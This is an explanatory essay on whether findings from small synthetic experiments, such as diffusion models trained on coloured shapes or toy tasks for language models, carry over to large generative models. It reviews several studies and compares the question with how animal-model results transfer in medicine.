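# Do small synthetic experiments tell us about large generative models?

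## What is a small synthetic experiment, and what could carry over from it to a large model?

In a small synthetic experiment, researchers train a neural network, usually a small one, on artificial data generated by rules that they wrote and can change. Together, these rules are called the data-generating process. For example, the rules might be to draw a circle or a triangle, make it red or blue, make it large or small, and put it on a blank background. Researchers run these experiments to learn about a much larger image, video or language model, called the target system, which they cannot retrain or take apart as freely. "Synthetic" here means that written rules produced the data, but in papers such as *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) it describes text that a large language model generated.

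Researchers say that a finding from the small system transfers when it also holds in the target system. A small study can yield several kinds of finding, and some may transfer when others don't, so the term is useful only when researchers say which finding they mean.

### Networks, training and generation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters. In each training step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models of up to eight billion parameters. Training one standard model of that size took 160,000 steps, each on roughly six million fragments of text, and cost about $100,000. Allen-Zhu estimates that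 a run on small artificial tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less, which is a large part of why people use such tasks.

A generative model is a network that produces new data resembling its training data. Diffusion models do this by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and gradually subtracts the noise the network predicts. A caption or label can guide what the picture shows.

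Transformers work on sequences of tokens, which are fragments of text or patches of an image. The network builds its representation of each token from a weighted mixture of the others, using an operation called attention, in which the weights depend on the content. A transformer language model predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Diffusion is a way of generating data and a transformer is a type of network, so one model can be both. The image model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses a transformer to denoise. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes a single transformer that predicts text token by token and also generates images by diffusion.

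The training distribution is the range of examples that training draws on and how often each kind occurs. The test distribution describes the examples used to measure performance afterwards in the same way. In a small synthetic experiment, the experimenter can deliberately make the two differ. Suppose the training set contains red circles, red triangles and blue circles, and the test asks for a blue triangle. A network that draws one has shown compositional generalization, which means producing a correct output for a combination of known concepts that never appeared together in training. When the training set is a few billion pictures from the web, it is hard to confirm that blue triangles are missing.

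Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran a study of this sort on coloured shapes in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Their dataset had 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels. The training set in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* had nearly 5 billion images, about a million times as many, which Tencent's team selected from a pool of more than 10 billion. The count understates the difference, because the 5,000 images show at most eight combinations of shape, colour and size. They would also have been too small for Tencent's training set, since the first stage of filtering removed every image below 512 pixels.

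Researchers differ on what counts as a "small" network. *Lens* (2026), which describes an image model trained on about 800 million pictures, uses the name "Lens-Toy" for three test models of 1.2 billion parameters each. Those small networks are trained on natural data, so they raise different questions from a small network trained on triangles.

### Simplifying the data, the network, or both

An AI experiment has two parts, a network and some data. A researcher can simplify either, both or neither, and Ziming Liu (2026) uses these four combinations to map the field in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* Liu came to AI from physics, where a toy model is a drastically simplified theory of some phenomenon and the data come from nature. AI researchers can design the data too.

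Theorists use simple data with a simple network because they can't prove much unless both are very simple. Liu's example is *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), which studies how attention comes to concentrate on a few tokens. The paper uses sequences of random vectors in which only the last vector matters for the answer, and it simplifies the attention layer until two differential equations can describe its training.

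For simple data with a complex network, Liu points to Allen-Zhu's work on language models. Allen-Zhu (2025), an earlier instalment of the *Physics of Language Models* series, compares network designs on five rule-generated tasks. In one task, the prompt encodes a scrambled chain of items, and the network has to name the item a given number of links further along without writing down the links between. Allen-Zhu used such tasks because ordinary training at the scale a university can afford was too noisy to tell the designs apart. A different random starting point could change a model's accuracy by two to four points. "Complex" here describes a network's design more than its size, since these networks have the layers of a real language model but fewer than 100 million parameters. The network in the coloured-shapes study fits the same category because it is a small version of a standard image-generating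 design.

Fitting a simple network to complex data resembles ordinary science, in which someone proposes a compact model for messy observations. In Liu's example, a researcher tests data for a certain symmetry by fitting a network that can only represent functions with that symmetry. A good fit suggests that the data have the symmetry. This finding is about the data, so it is less relevant to what large networks do.

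Mainstream AI, including HunyuanImage 3.0, combines complex data with a complex network. Liu calls every other combination a toy model. Small synthetic experiments are the toy models that use simple data, with either a simple or a complex network. The boundary is not sharp because, as Liu stresses, both the data and the network can be made gradually more realistic.

Liu also reports the standard complaint that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. In a companion essay, *What's the difference*, Liu attributes the doubt about transfer from small models to the "scaling camp". The complaint is fair, and Liu's own experience supports it. A diffusion model trained on small photographs showed a curious effect, and a student recreated the situation with points in a plane and a very simple network. The effect appeared there too, but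 it remained unclear whether it had the same cause, and the measure that worked in the toy model did not carry over to the original.

### Five kinds of finding

The complaint contains two separate worries, whether a result recurs in a large model and why. Studying small systems requires finer distinctions. The table uses an invented experiment in which a network trains on red circles, red triangles and blue circles, and the experimenter repeatedly asks it for a blue triangle.

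| Kind of finding | Invented example | It transfers if, in the large model, ... |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The network draws its first blue triangle long after it has mastered the three combinations in the training set. | new combinations also arrive late |
| Effect of a control variable | The rarer blue is in the training set, the later the blue triangle arrives. | rarity also lengthens the delay |
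| Quantitative law | Halving the share of blue pictures doubles the number of training steps before the blue triangle arrives. | the factor is again two |
| Mechanism | One group of internal units sets the colour, another sets the shape, and a blue triangle needs both. | the same division of labour exists inside |
| Practical advice | To get blue triangles sooner, add blue circles to the training set before adding more red triangles. | people who follow the advice get what they wanted |

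Here, a control variable is a property of the data, the network or the training that the experimenter can set and that changes the outcome. Statisticians often use the phrase for something they hold fixed. A mechanism is the computation inside the trained network that produces the behaviour.

Some of these kinds depend on others. If halving the share of blue doubles the delay in the large model, then the delay exists there and rarity lengthens it. But the delay could exist without depending on rarity, or it could depend on rarity by a different factor. So of these three, the quantitative law is the strongest claim about the large model and the phenomenon is the weakest.

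It is harder to tell whether the mechanism carries over. A large model might also be slow to draw blue triangles, but because captions on the web seldom mention a triangle's colour, and its internal units might not separate colour from shape at all. Judged by the pictures alone, it would still match the small network perfectly. Practical advice is even less closely tied to the mechanism, since it can work when the explanation behind it is wrong. Even with the right explanation, the advice can fail, for instance if the extra blue circles make the model worse at something its owner cares about more.

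In the work of Zucchet and colleagues, one kind of finding held after a change of system and another did not. When their simplified attention layer is trained, its performance stays nearly flat for a long time and then improves sharply. Researchers call such a sudden rise in ability emergence. Both the plateau and the sharp improvement follow from the equations. At the start, the layer spreads its attention evenly over the whole sequence, so the one vector that matters contributes very little. Attention starts to shift only after the rest of the network has learned from that weak signal. The shift then strengthens the signal, and improvements in attention and in the rest of the network speed each other up. Repeating the important vector several times within a sequence shortens the plateau.

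The plateau's length also followed a law, growing almost in proportion to the sequence length, shrinking almost in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions, and growing with the dimension of the vectors (how many numbers each contains) to the power 0.49, roughly a square root.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard two-layer transformer on a somewhat more realistic version of the task. The plateau and the sharp improvement appeared again, and repetition again shortened the plateau, so both the phenomenon and the effect of the control variable transferred. However, the exponents in the power law for the plateau's length changed. Those for sequence length and repetition fell in size from 0.99 to 0.80, while the exponent for dimension rose from 0.49 to 1.29. If the dimension increases sixteenfold, the plateau becomes about four times as long under the simplified layer's law and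 about 36 times as long under the transformer's. Anyone who had used the first law to plan the transformer experiment would have stopped training far too early. For another form of repetition, in which one particular vector appears in many different sequences, no power law fitted the transformer accurately, although the direction of the effect stayed the same.

Further tests showed that the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), the architecture and the details of the task all influence the exponents. This is discouraging for quantitative laws, since a large model differs from a small one in all three. But a two-layer transformer is also a small system, so the comparison tests a change of design and does not directly test the effect of size.

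There is evidence that practical advice from small synthetic experiments can carry over to much larger models. In 2025, Allen-Zhu found that networks do better on small artificial tasks with Canon layers, which take little compute and mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. The 2026 study added these layers to transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The layers helped in every matched comparison, and at 8 billion parameters, models with them needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same score on a broad multiple-choice exam. Allen-Zhu was testing his own prediction, which calls for some caution, but the code and results are public and the comparisons held up at more than one learning rate.

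The advice therefore transferred, but the size of the benefit on the artificial tasks would have been a poor guide to what a developer could expect. On those tasks, Canon layers raised what Allen-Zhu calls reasoning depth by 200 to 400 percent. In the large transformers, they raised the average score on 13 ordinary benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The two figures measure different skills, so they can't be compared directly.

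For one of the small-scale findings in the same work, the test on large models was inconclusive. On the artificial tasks, transformers learned to follow chains of several links faster than linear models, which replace full attention with a running memory that needs less computation. Allen-Zhu looked for this difference in the large models with a two-link question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated for each of them that someone else was born in the same year, and then asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Almost every model scored close to that. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Because nearly all the models were guessing, their scores cannot show which design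 learns the skill faster. The small networks had practised on such chains throughout their training, but the web text apparently gave the large models too little practice for a useful comparison.

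## What does such a study do, from question to conclusion?

The coloured-shapes experiment began with a puzzle about Stable Diffusion, a large, widely used text-to-image model. It can combine some concepts into pictures unlike any it trained on, but it fails unpredictably on other combinations. Other image models share this weakness. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, asked a leading model for a yellow strawberry and got a red one. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that text-to-image models were more than 80 percent accurate when a request involved one object, but often less than 50 percent accurate when it involved several.

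The cause is hard to find in the large model. Perhaps its training set had no yellow strawberries, or the captions seldom mentioned a strawberry's colour. Telling these explanations apart would require retraining the model on different data, which is far easier with a small model. Okawa and colleagues asked which properties of the training data determine whether, and when, a small diffusion model learns to compose concepts.

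### A cube of concepts

Okawa and colleagues define a concept variable as a property that the data-generating process can set. In the coloured-shapes data, the concept variables are shape, size and colour. A concept class is the set of all images that share the same values for these variables, such as the large red circles. The concept distance between two classes is the number of variables on which they differ, so a large red circle is at distance 1 from a large blue circle and at distance 3 from a small blue triangle. The concept graph has one node for every class and an edge between any two classes at distance 1, so three two-valued variables give a cube.

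In the main experiment, the network trained on four corners of the cube: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. These classes include both values of every concept. The test used the other four classes. Small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles are one step from the nearest training class, and small blue triangles are two steps away.

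The network's denoiser was a U-Net, which compresses an image to a coarse summary and then expands it again. During the expansion, it received the requested shape, size and colour as labels rather than as a sentence. This removes language from the problem, and with it one suspected cause of failure in large models. Jeong and colleagues note that some researchers blame the component that reads the prompt.

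After every epoch, or pass through the training set, the network generated 50 images of each class. Three simple classifiers, called probes, judged the images, one each for shape, size and colour. Each probe gave 1 for a correct property and 0 for a wrong one, and an image's score was the product of the three, so a single error reduced it to zero. The accuracy for a class was the average score of its 50 images. The probes made no errors on held-out images from the original data, which is reassuring as long as the generated images look much like those. With only 50 images, an accuracy near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between classes could easily be due to chance.

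### The order of learning

By the fourth epoch, the network drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it strongly favoured red, whatever the request. Around epoch 20 it produced blue for the unseen classes one step from the training set, and around epoch 40 for the small blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues conclude that concept distance determines the order in which the network learns new combinations. They found the same order after adding a fourth concept, a black or white background, which puts one class three steps away. Removing the attention layer also made little difference.

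Accuracy on the small blue triangle stayed low for much of training and then rose steeply, while a score that adds the three probe results instead of multiplying them rose steadily. A network that always gets shape and size right but colour wrong scores 67 percent if the three results are averaged and zero if they are multiplied. Okawa and colleagues consider the smooth curve misleading, because composition requires all the concepts at once and so cannot succeed until the network has learned the slowest one.

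Colour was the slowest in this run, well behind the other two factors. Once those two were close to 1, the product of all three nearly equalled the colour factor alone. So the steep part of the curve mostly reflects how fast the network learned to make small triangles blue, and the multiplication explains why the score stayed so low until then.

The reason colour came last is less clear. Okawa and colleagues point out that blue was the rarer colour in the training set. But blue, triangles and small objects each appeared in only one of the four training classes, so if the classes were equally large, all three were equally rare.

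They studied rarity directly by varying the number of images in one training class from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the network to start changing colours. But adding large red triangles had little effect until their number reached a critical threshold, when the network learned to change shapes. The network needed more examples to produce unseen combinations than to produce the training classes.

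This result leads Okawa and colleagues to suggest that a developer who wants to stop a model from producing some harmful kind of image might not have to remove every example from the training data, as long as the number left is below the threshold. But the experiment gives no reason to expect a large model to have a threshold of similar size, and a developer who relied on the wrong number might not notice until the model produced the images. Frequency may also matter less in busier pictures. Jeong and colleagues trained diffusion models on scenes with up to ten objects and found that, when data were scarce, crowding hurt performance more than imbalance between concepts did. The models also got worse at combining concepts as more combinations were held out of training.

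The last of the main experiments used a misleading training set of large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. The only small shapes were triangles, and when Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the network drew small triangles. They then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on additional examples. After they added large blue triangles, the network still could not change an object's size correctly. Adding small circles overwrote concepts it had already learned, including the shape and colour of large blue triangles.

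Another set of runs does not fit the framework well. The concept graph is symmetric, so swapping the two values of a concept throughout the training set should change nothing that the graph describes. Okawa and colleagues tested two swapped versions of the ordinary training set and two of the misleading one. A model trained on one swapped version of the ordinary set failed, producing triangles in place of small circles, while a model trained on one swapped version of the misleading set produced correct pictures for every class. They attribute the failures to a bias towards triangles when objects are small. Even in this small system, a class's position on the graph is not enough to predict success, because what the shapes look like also matters.

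### A formula for sudden composition

Okawa and colleagues use a little mathematics to show why composition might look sudden. Suppose a task requires n basic abilities, and in every training step the network has the same probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks. The chance of missing an ability for t steps in a row is (1 − p)^t, so the chance of having it by then is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the network learns the abilities independently, the chance of having all n is the product of n such terms:

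P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

To find how long the network needs to reach a chosen probability P*, set P(n) equal to P*, take the nth root of both sides and solve for t:

t* = log(1 − (P*)^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step

With p = 0.05 and P* = 0.5, a single ability takes 14 steps, while 2, 4 and 8 abilities take 24, 36 and 49. Each doubling of the number of abilities adds 10 to 13 steps, so the time grows roughly logarithmically. Even 1,024 abilities would take only 143 steps. Okawa and colleagues infer that a network trained for long enough should show an explosion of capabilities, because a few basic abilities allow many combinations and the longer combinations take only a little longer to learn than the short ones.

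The table also gives the steps at which the probability passes 10 and 90 percent, again with p = 0.05.

| Abilities needed (n) | Step at 10 percent | Step at 50 percent | Step at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 58 |
| 4 | 17 | 36 | 72 |
| 8 | 28 | 49 | 85 |

Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger n as much sharper, which is true relative to the waiting time. In absolute terms, the climb from 10 to 90 percent gets longer, from 42 steps for one ability to 57 for eight. A larger n adds a flat stretch at the start. After 14 steps, the network probably has any given ability, but the chance that it has all eight is about half a percent.

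The derivation assumes, as Okawa and colleagues state, that learning one ability does not affect learning another and that the network never forgets an ability. It also gives every ability the same p, although the network clearly learned colour more slowly than shape and size. They did not design the experiment to test these assumptions, but several of its results count against them.

The timing is the clearest case. By about epoch 20, the network could draw large blue triangles and small blue circles, so it could change shape, size and colour. According to the formula, it should then have been able to draw a small blue triangle, but that took about 20 more epochs. The network apparently learned to make things blue gradually, extending the ability to the more distant class later, rather than simply having or lacking it. With the misleading training set, the abilities were not independent,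 because the network tied size to shape. Fine-tuning caused outright forgetting, but the formula does not cover that second round of training.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, later worked out a theory of the learning process in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They reduce composition to copying a list of numbers in which each position stands for a concept. Only one concept is strongly present in each training example, but all of them are in the test. They show that in a single-layer network with very small initial parameters, the output for each concept approaches its target in proportion to 1 − e^(−at). The rate a is higher for concepts that move the data further or have more varied examples. This curve has the same form as 1 − (1 − p)^t, and each concept follows its own curve independently of the others, as assumed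 in the formula.

With two layers, the network no longer learns the concepts independently. It learns the concept with the strongest signal first, which then suppresses connections that had been helping with the others. As a result, the network's answer to the unseen combination can improve, get worse and improve again. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a diffusion model trained on large red, large blue and small red circles when they asked it for small blue ones.

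The formula therefore poorly describes how even small networks learn, but the looser idea behind it still holds. A network cannot do a task that needs several abilities until it has all of them, however each one develops.

### From shapes to faces

Okawa and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model on 15,000 labelled celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels. The three concepts were gender, smiling and hair colour. Accuracy again tended to rise first for classes one step from the training set and then for the class two steps away. Men were less common than women in the data, and the model took longer to draw them correctly, especially in the more distant classes.

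One class broke the expected order. Although it was a step away from the training set, its accuracy rose before that of the training classes. Okawa and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the gender imbalance in the data. But if frequency can outweigh distance, predicting the order of learning requires a rule for weighing the two, and the concept graph doesn't provide one.

They say the results extend only partially to faces. Some classes never reached full accuracy, which they attribute to limited training time. Classifier errors are another likely reason. The classifiers labelled gender, smiling and hair colour correctly 96, 86 and 95 percent of the time, so if their errors were independent, even perfect pictures would have scored only about 78 percent. The check is useful because it replaces drawn shapes with natural photographs, but the network was still small.

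### The hypothesis and the disclaimer

Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that compositional tasks are part of the reason why ability increases nonlinearly in "large neural networks" as size and computing power grow. The claim is modest, but it is about larger networks with more computing power, whereas the experiment followed networks through training. The formula would cover larger networks only if extra size helped with each basic ability in much the same way as extra training steps do, which the experiment did not examine.

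They treat the coloured shapes as a model experimental system, a simplified and controllable system for forming hypotheses about a more complex one, and compare it to an animal model in medicine. They offer frameworks, control variables and hypotheses for studying large models, but explicitly draw no conclusions about those models. The concept graph is a framework, concept distance and frequency are control variables, and the multiplicative account of emergence is a hypothesis. They therefore do not present the study as evidence that Stable Diffusion learns concepts in this order, has these thresholds or fails for these reasons.

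Okawa and colleagues are less careful elsewhere. In the abstract, they describe their finding as "partially explaining emergent phenomena seen in generative models", without calling this a hypothesis. Based on the face experiment, they also advise practitioners to keep training a model after it has mastered its training set, so that it learns to depict underrepresented groups properly. Under the disclaimer, both the explanation and the advice would be proposals to test on a large model, but a reader who saw only the abstract could easily mistake the explanation for a result.

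### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

So far, an ability has counted as learned when the network draws the right picture on request. Park and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the earlier study, looked for signs that the network has the ability before then. They trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and tested them on small blue circles. They tracked learning on a map they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. Classifiers judged the size and colour of each network's images at each stage of training, and the results traced a path across the map.

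The study added a control variable, concept signal, which measures how much an image changes when the value of a concept changes (formally, the size of the derivative of the image with respect to the concept). Park and colleagues strengthened the signal for colour by making the red and blue more distinct, and for size by making the large and small circles differ more. The stronger a concept's signal, the fewer training steps the network needed to get that concept right in the unseen class.

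Concept signal does not obviously explain why colour came last. Changing an object from red to blue alters every pixel of it, which should produce a strong signal unless the two shades were close.

When one signal was stronger than the other, the network took an indirect path on the map. If size had the stronger signal, a network meant to draw small blue circles first drew something close to small red ones, a class from its training set. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. The path then turned suddenly towards blue. The more unequal the signals were, the longer the network took to draw small blue circles.

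Park and colleagues suspected that by the time of the turn, the network could already control size and colour separately, though it still drew the wrong picture. They tested this on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The network converts the requested size and colour into an internal vector. In one test, they added a component for "blue" to this vector and subtracted one for "large". In the other, which they call overprompting, they requested a more extreme blue than the training examples had used. Both methods worked consistently in five runs, from as early as step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others failed.

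The comparison somewhat favours the special methods, because the ordinary prompt had only one attempt. For overprompting, Park and colleagues tried five shades, including the ordinary blue, and reported the best result. For the internal intervention, they tried a range of strengths for each component. The extra attempts cannot explain the main pattern, though, because neither special method worked before the turn, and both began to work at about the same step in every run.

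Park and colleagues think that the network learns in the remaining steps to connect the request to an ability it already has. To check, they took the part that processes the request from the finished network and put it into earlier copies. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked at about the same early stage as the special methods. In others they did not, so the support for this explanation is mixed. If the explanation is right, the sudden rise that Okawa and colleagues measured may partly show when their network began to respond to the request, and the ability to compose may have come earlier.

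From these results, Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently during training, and that ordinary prompts may fail to reveal them. They acknowledge that their set-up is simple and that most of their evidence comes from synthetic data, but some comes from CelebA. In one CelebA test, a network never learned to draw women with hats on request in two million training steps, but the internal intervention produced such pictures from about step 500,000. A second test, with smiling women, gave weaker support than they suggest in the main text. They write there that the network learned to generalize after a sudden turn, but they report in the appendix that it had not fully done so after two million steps. They also tried overprompting on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it could improve composition, which they present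 as a simple proof of concept.

A further experiment imitates the yellow strawberry. Captions for red strawberries often leave out the colour, so a model may learn to treat red as part of what "strawberry" means. Park and colleagues trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. The more often they hid it, the longer the networks took to learn to draw a blue triangle. When they hid it in more of the prompts, the triangle came out purple, and when they hid it in all of them, it came out red. With the word hidden in half of the prompts, ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached full accuracy after about 1,000. If a large model draws red strawberries on every request, this suggests counting how often its training captions mention the colour and testing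 whether a more emphatic request for yellow succeeds.

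## How far does the comparison with animal models in medicine hold?

Okawa and colleagues compare their coloured shapes to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists study to form hypotheses about the human brain. Medical researchers use animals for more than forming hypotheses. Green, in *Animal Models of Human Disease*, treats them as substitutes for human patients before clinical trials. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, note that researchers use mice to explore how diseases work, evaluate treatments and decide which drugs should go on to human trials. A hypothesis can be wrong and still be worth testing, but someone choosing a drug for patients needs the animal result to be a reasonable guide to the human one. So the comparison can make a small synthetic experiment sound modest or authoritative, depending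 on which use of animals the reader has in mind.

### Three tests of an animal model

In 1984, the psychologist Paul Willner proposed three tests for animal models of depression, and researchers have since applied them to many other conditions. A model has face validity if the animal's condition looks like the human one, such as in its symptoms. It has construct validity if the condition arises from the same causes. It has predictive validity if treatments have the same success or failure in the animal as in people. Later revisions divide these tests further, for example by separating what triggers a disease from the bodily process that sustains it.

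The tests correspond roughly to three of the kinds of finding a small synthetic experiment can yield. Face validity applies to phenomena, construct validity to mechanisms, and predictive validity to practical advice.

The experiment in which Park and colleagues hid the word "red" has good face validity, since their network failed to follow a prompt for blue much as the large model failed to follow one for a yellow strawberry. Other failures look less alike. When Okawa and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for pandas in unusual colours, it sometimes changed the background or the lighting instead of the panda. A network trained only on coloured shapes against a plain background cannot make the same mistake with lighting, because its images have none.

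Construct validity is harder to judge because nobody is sure of the cause in the large model. In the small system, the experimenters know exactly which combinations were missing from the training set, so they know more about the cause than psychiatrists know about the causes of depression. Okawa and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion was trained on few images of pandas in other colours. If they are right, the cause would match the one in their experiment, but they are guessing about the training set.

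There is a little evidence that small synthetic experiments have predictive validity. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers and, more tentatively, overprompting helped in such experiments and then in large models. But to judge how well the experiments predict, we would also need to know how many ideas looked good in them and then failed in a large model. Similarly, if every drug works in a certain strain of mouse, testing on that strain doesn't help researchers choose between drugs.

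### How often animal results carry over

To measure how often therapies tested in animals advance to human use, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, collected 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 human diseases. For each therapy, they looked for the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomized controlled trial (in which chance decides which patients receive the treatment) and regulatory approval. To allow time for development, they based their main figures on the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Half of these had reached a human study, 40 percent a randomized trial and 5 percent approval.

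Ineichen and colleagues also checked whether animal and human studies agreed for 62 therapies, each with at least five published animal studies. The results were positive in 79 percent of the animal studies, 62 percent of the clinical studies and 50 percent of the randomized trials. They summarize the agreement as "86% concordance", which refers to a ratio of 0.86 between the rates of positive results in clinical and animal studies, pooled over the therapies. It is not the share of therapies that gave the same result in animals and people. The pooled ratio could be 1, or perfect agreement, even if one therapy succeeded twice as often in people as in animals and another succeeded half as often.

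| Field | Therapies followed for 10 years | Reached a human study | Reached a randomized trial | Approved | Ratio of positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Circulatory disease, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Musculoskeletal disease | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% | 0.67 |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% | 0.66 |

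Circulatory disease has one of the highest ratios and almost no approvals, while cancer has a low ratio and the most approvals. The cancer ratio comes from only three therapies, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, the two measures can clearly differ, because they cover different therapies (half of the 281 were never tested in people) and use different standards of success. Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if its authors concluded that the treatment had helped, on any outcome. Approval requires much stronger evidence. If every animal study and every small early trial in a field reported success, the ratio would be 1 even if no therapy was ever approved.

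Ineichen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Strict trials and regulators may be rejecting useful treatments, or the animal studies and early human trials may share weaknesses, such as a lack of randomization and blinding, that make treatments look better than they are. They lean towards the second, partly because fewer therapies survive as the studies become more rigorous, but this would also happen if regulators were too strict. Evidence on the size of effects is more persuasive. A review of 37 stroke treatments found that their benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials and again in large trials. In a review of a cancer-killing virus, tumours shrank in 80 to 100 percent of animals but in at most 24 percent of patients, and the more rigorous studies found smaller effects.

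If the second explanation is right, animal and early human studies agree partly because both contain the same errors. Studies of small and large neural networks can also share errors. If researchers try several prompts on a small model and a large one and report the best result for each, both models will look more capable than they are, and the agreement between them won't be evidence of a common mechanism.

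The 5 percent figure also depends heavily on which therapies are counted. Circulatory disease accounts for 59 percent of them, and outside that field the approval rate is about one in ten. Ineichen and colleagues found the therapies through reviews about translation from animals to people, which researchers may write more often in fields that already have some successes. For 49 therapies, almost a third of those with a human study, the first published animal experiment came after the first clinical trial, an order that doesn't fit the idea of carrying a result from animals to people.

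Other counts vary just as much with the definition of success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviews treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, including 83 drug therapies with enough clinical data to classify. Only three of the 83, or 4 percent, were new drugs that gained approval for the condition tested in the animals. Four more count as successes with caveats, and 29 had approval for a different condition. Including both groups raises the figure to 43 percent. *Animal to human translation* cites an earlier analysis of 101 articles that reported promising new interventions, partly on the basis of animal data. Clinical trials tested 16 of the interventions and found a benefit for 12, so the success rate is 12 percent if all 101 articles count and 75 percent if only the tested interventions do.

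Nobody seems to have made a similar count for small synthetic experiments, and it would be hard to do. Clinical trials and drug approvals leave public records, but a developer who tries an idea from a toy task on a large model and sees no benefit has little reason to publish. A list of published successes would therefore be a poor guide to how often such ideas transfer.

Medical researchers disagree about how to respond to the record of animal models. *The 5% Problem* reports that some defend the models as indispensable in certain fields, some consider them exhausted, and many cite the 5 percent figure while continuing their animal experiments. The article describes that figure as a share of the interventions that succeed in animals, but Ineichen and colleagues counted animal-tested therapies whether or not they had succeeded. Regulators no longer treat animal tests as essential. In the United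 States, a 2022 law removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials, and in 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced plans to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies. Doubts about accuracy contributed to these changes, but so did cost and concern for animals.

### One set of data, two verdicts on mice

Researchers can disagree about whether an animal is a good model even when they have full data from both species. The best-known dispute began when Seok and colleagues asked why nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients had all failed. They compared gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is, in mice and people. The human data came from the white blood cells of 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial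 poison. Each condition had a matching mouse model, with 16 treated mice and 16 controls.

Seok and colleagues selected genes whose activity had changed at least twofold in the human conditions. Of these, 4,918 had a counterpart in the mouse data. They measured how closely the changes in two groups matched using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. Between human injuries and human burns, R² was 0.91, and 97 percent of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and between 47 and 63 percent of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

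Takao and Miyakawa (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that genomic responses in mouse models "greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases". They found correlations of 0.43 to 0.68, with 77 to 93 percent of the genes changing in the same direction. *Pick one* (2014) reports that they blamed the earlier result entirely on "the inappropriately biased methodologies" of Seok and colleagues.

The main difference was that Takao and Miyakawa used only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Suppose, for example, that 100 genes respond in people. In mice, 20 of them respond, 18 in the same direction as in people, and the other 80 fluctuate at random. About 40 of those 80 will happen to move the same way as in people. Seok and colleagues would count all 100 genes and find agreement in about 58 percent, close to chance. Takao and Miyakawa would count only the 20 and find agreement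 in 90 percent.

The gap between the two analyses looked wider because Seok and colleagues reported squared correlations, which are smaller, while Takao and Miyakawa reported unsquared ones. The Hospitalist gives the same type of unsquared correlation for both: 0.14 to 0.28 in the first analysis, for human burns against several mouse models, and 0.36 to 0.59 in the second. So the new selection of genes raised the correlations, but even the highest corresponds to an R² of only about 0.35.

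Both analyses can be correct, because they answer different questions. The first measures how much of the human response appears in mice, which is very little. The second tests whether the genes that respond in both species do so in the same way, and mostly they do. A researcher who has only mice and wants to know what will happen in people has a different question, and would have to start from the genes that respond in mice. Seok and colleagues tried this as a check on their own selection, and R² for the mouse genes still did not exceed 0.22. Their pessimism is therefore better supported than the word "greatly" in the other paper's title.

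Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, used all the measured genes, rather than a selection, to work out which pathways (groups of genes that act together) were more or less active than normal. They then calculated how well the state of the inflammatory pathways in one study predicted their state in another. The average was 61 percent between two human studies, 44 percent between two mouse studies and 48 percent between a human and a mouse study.

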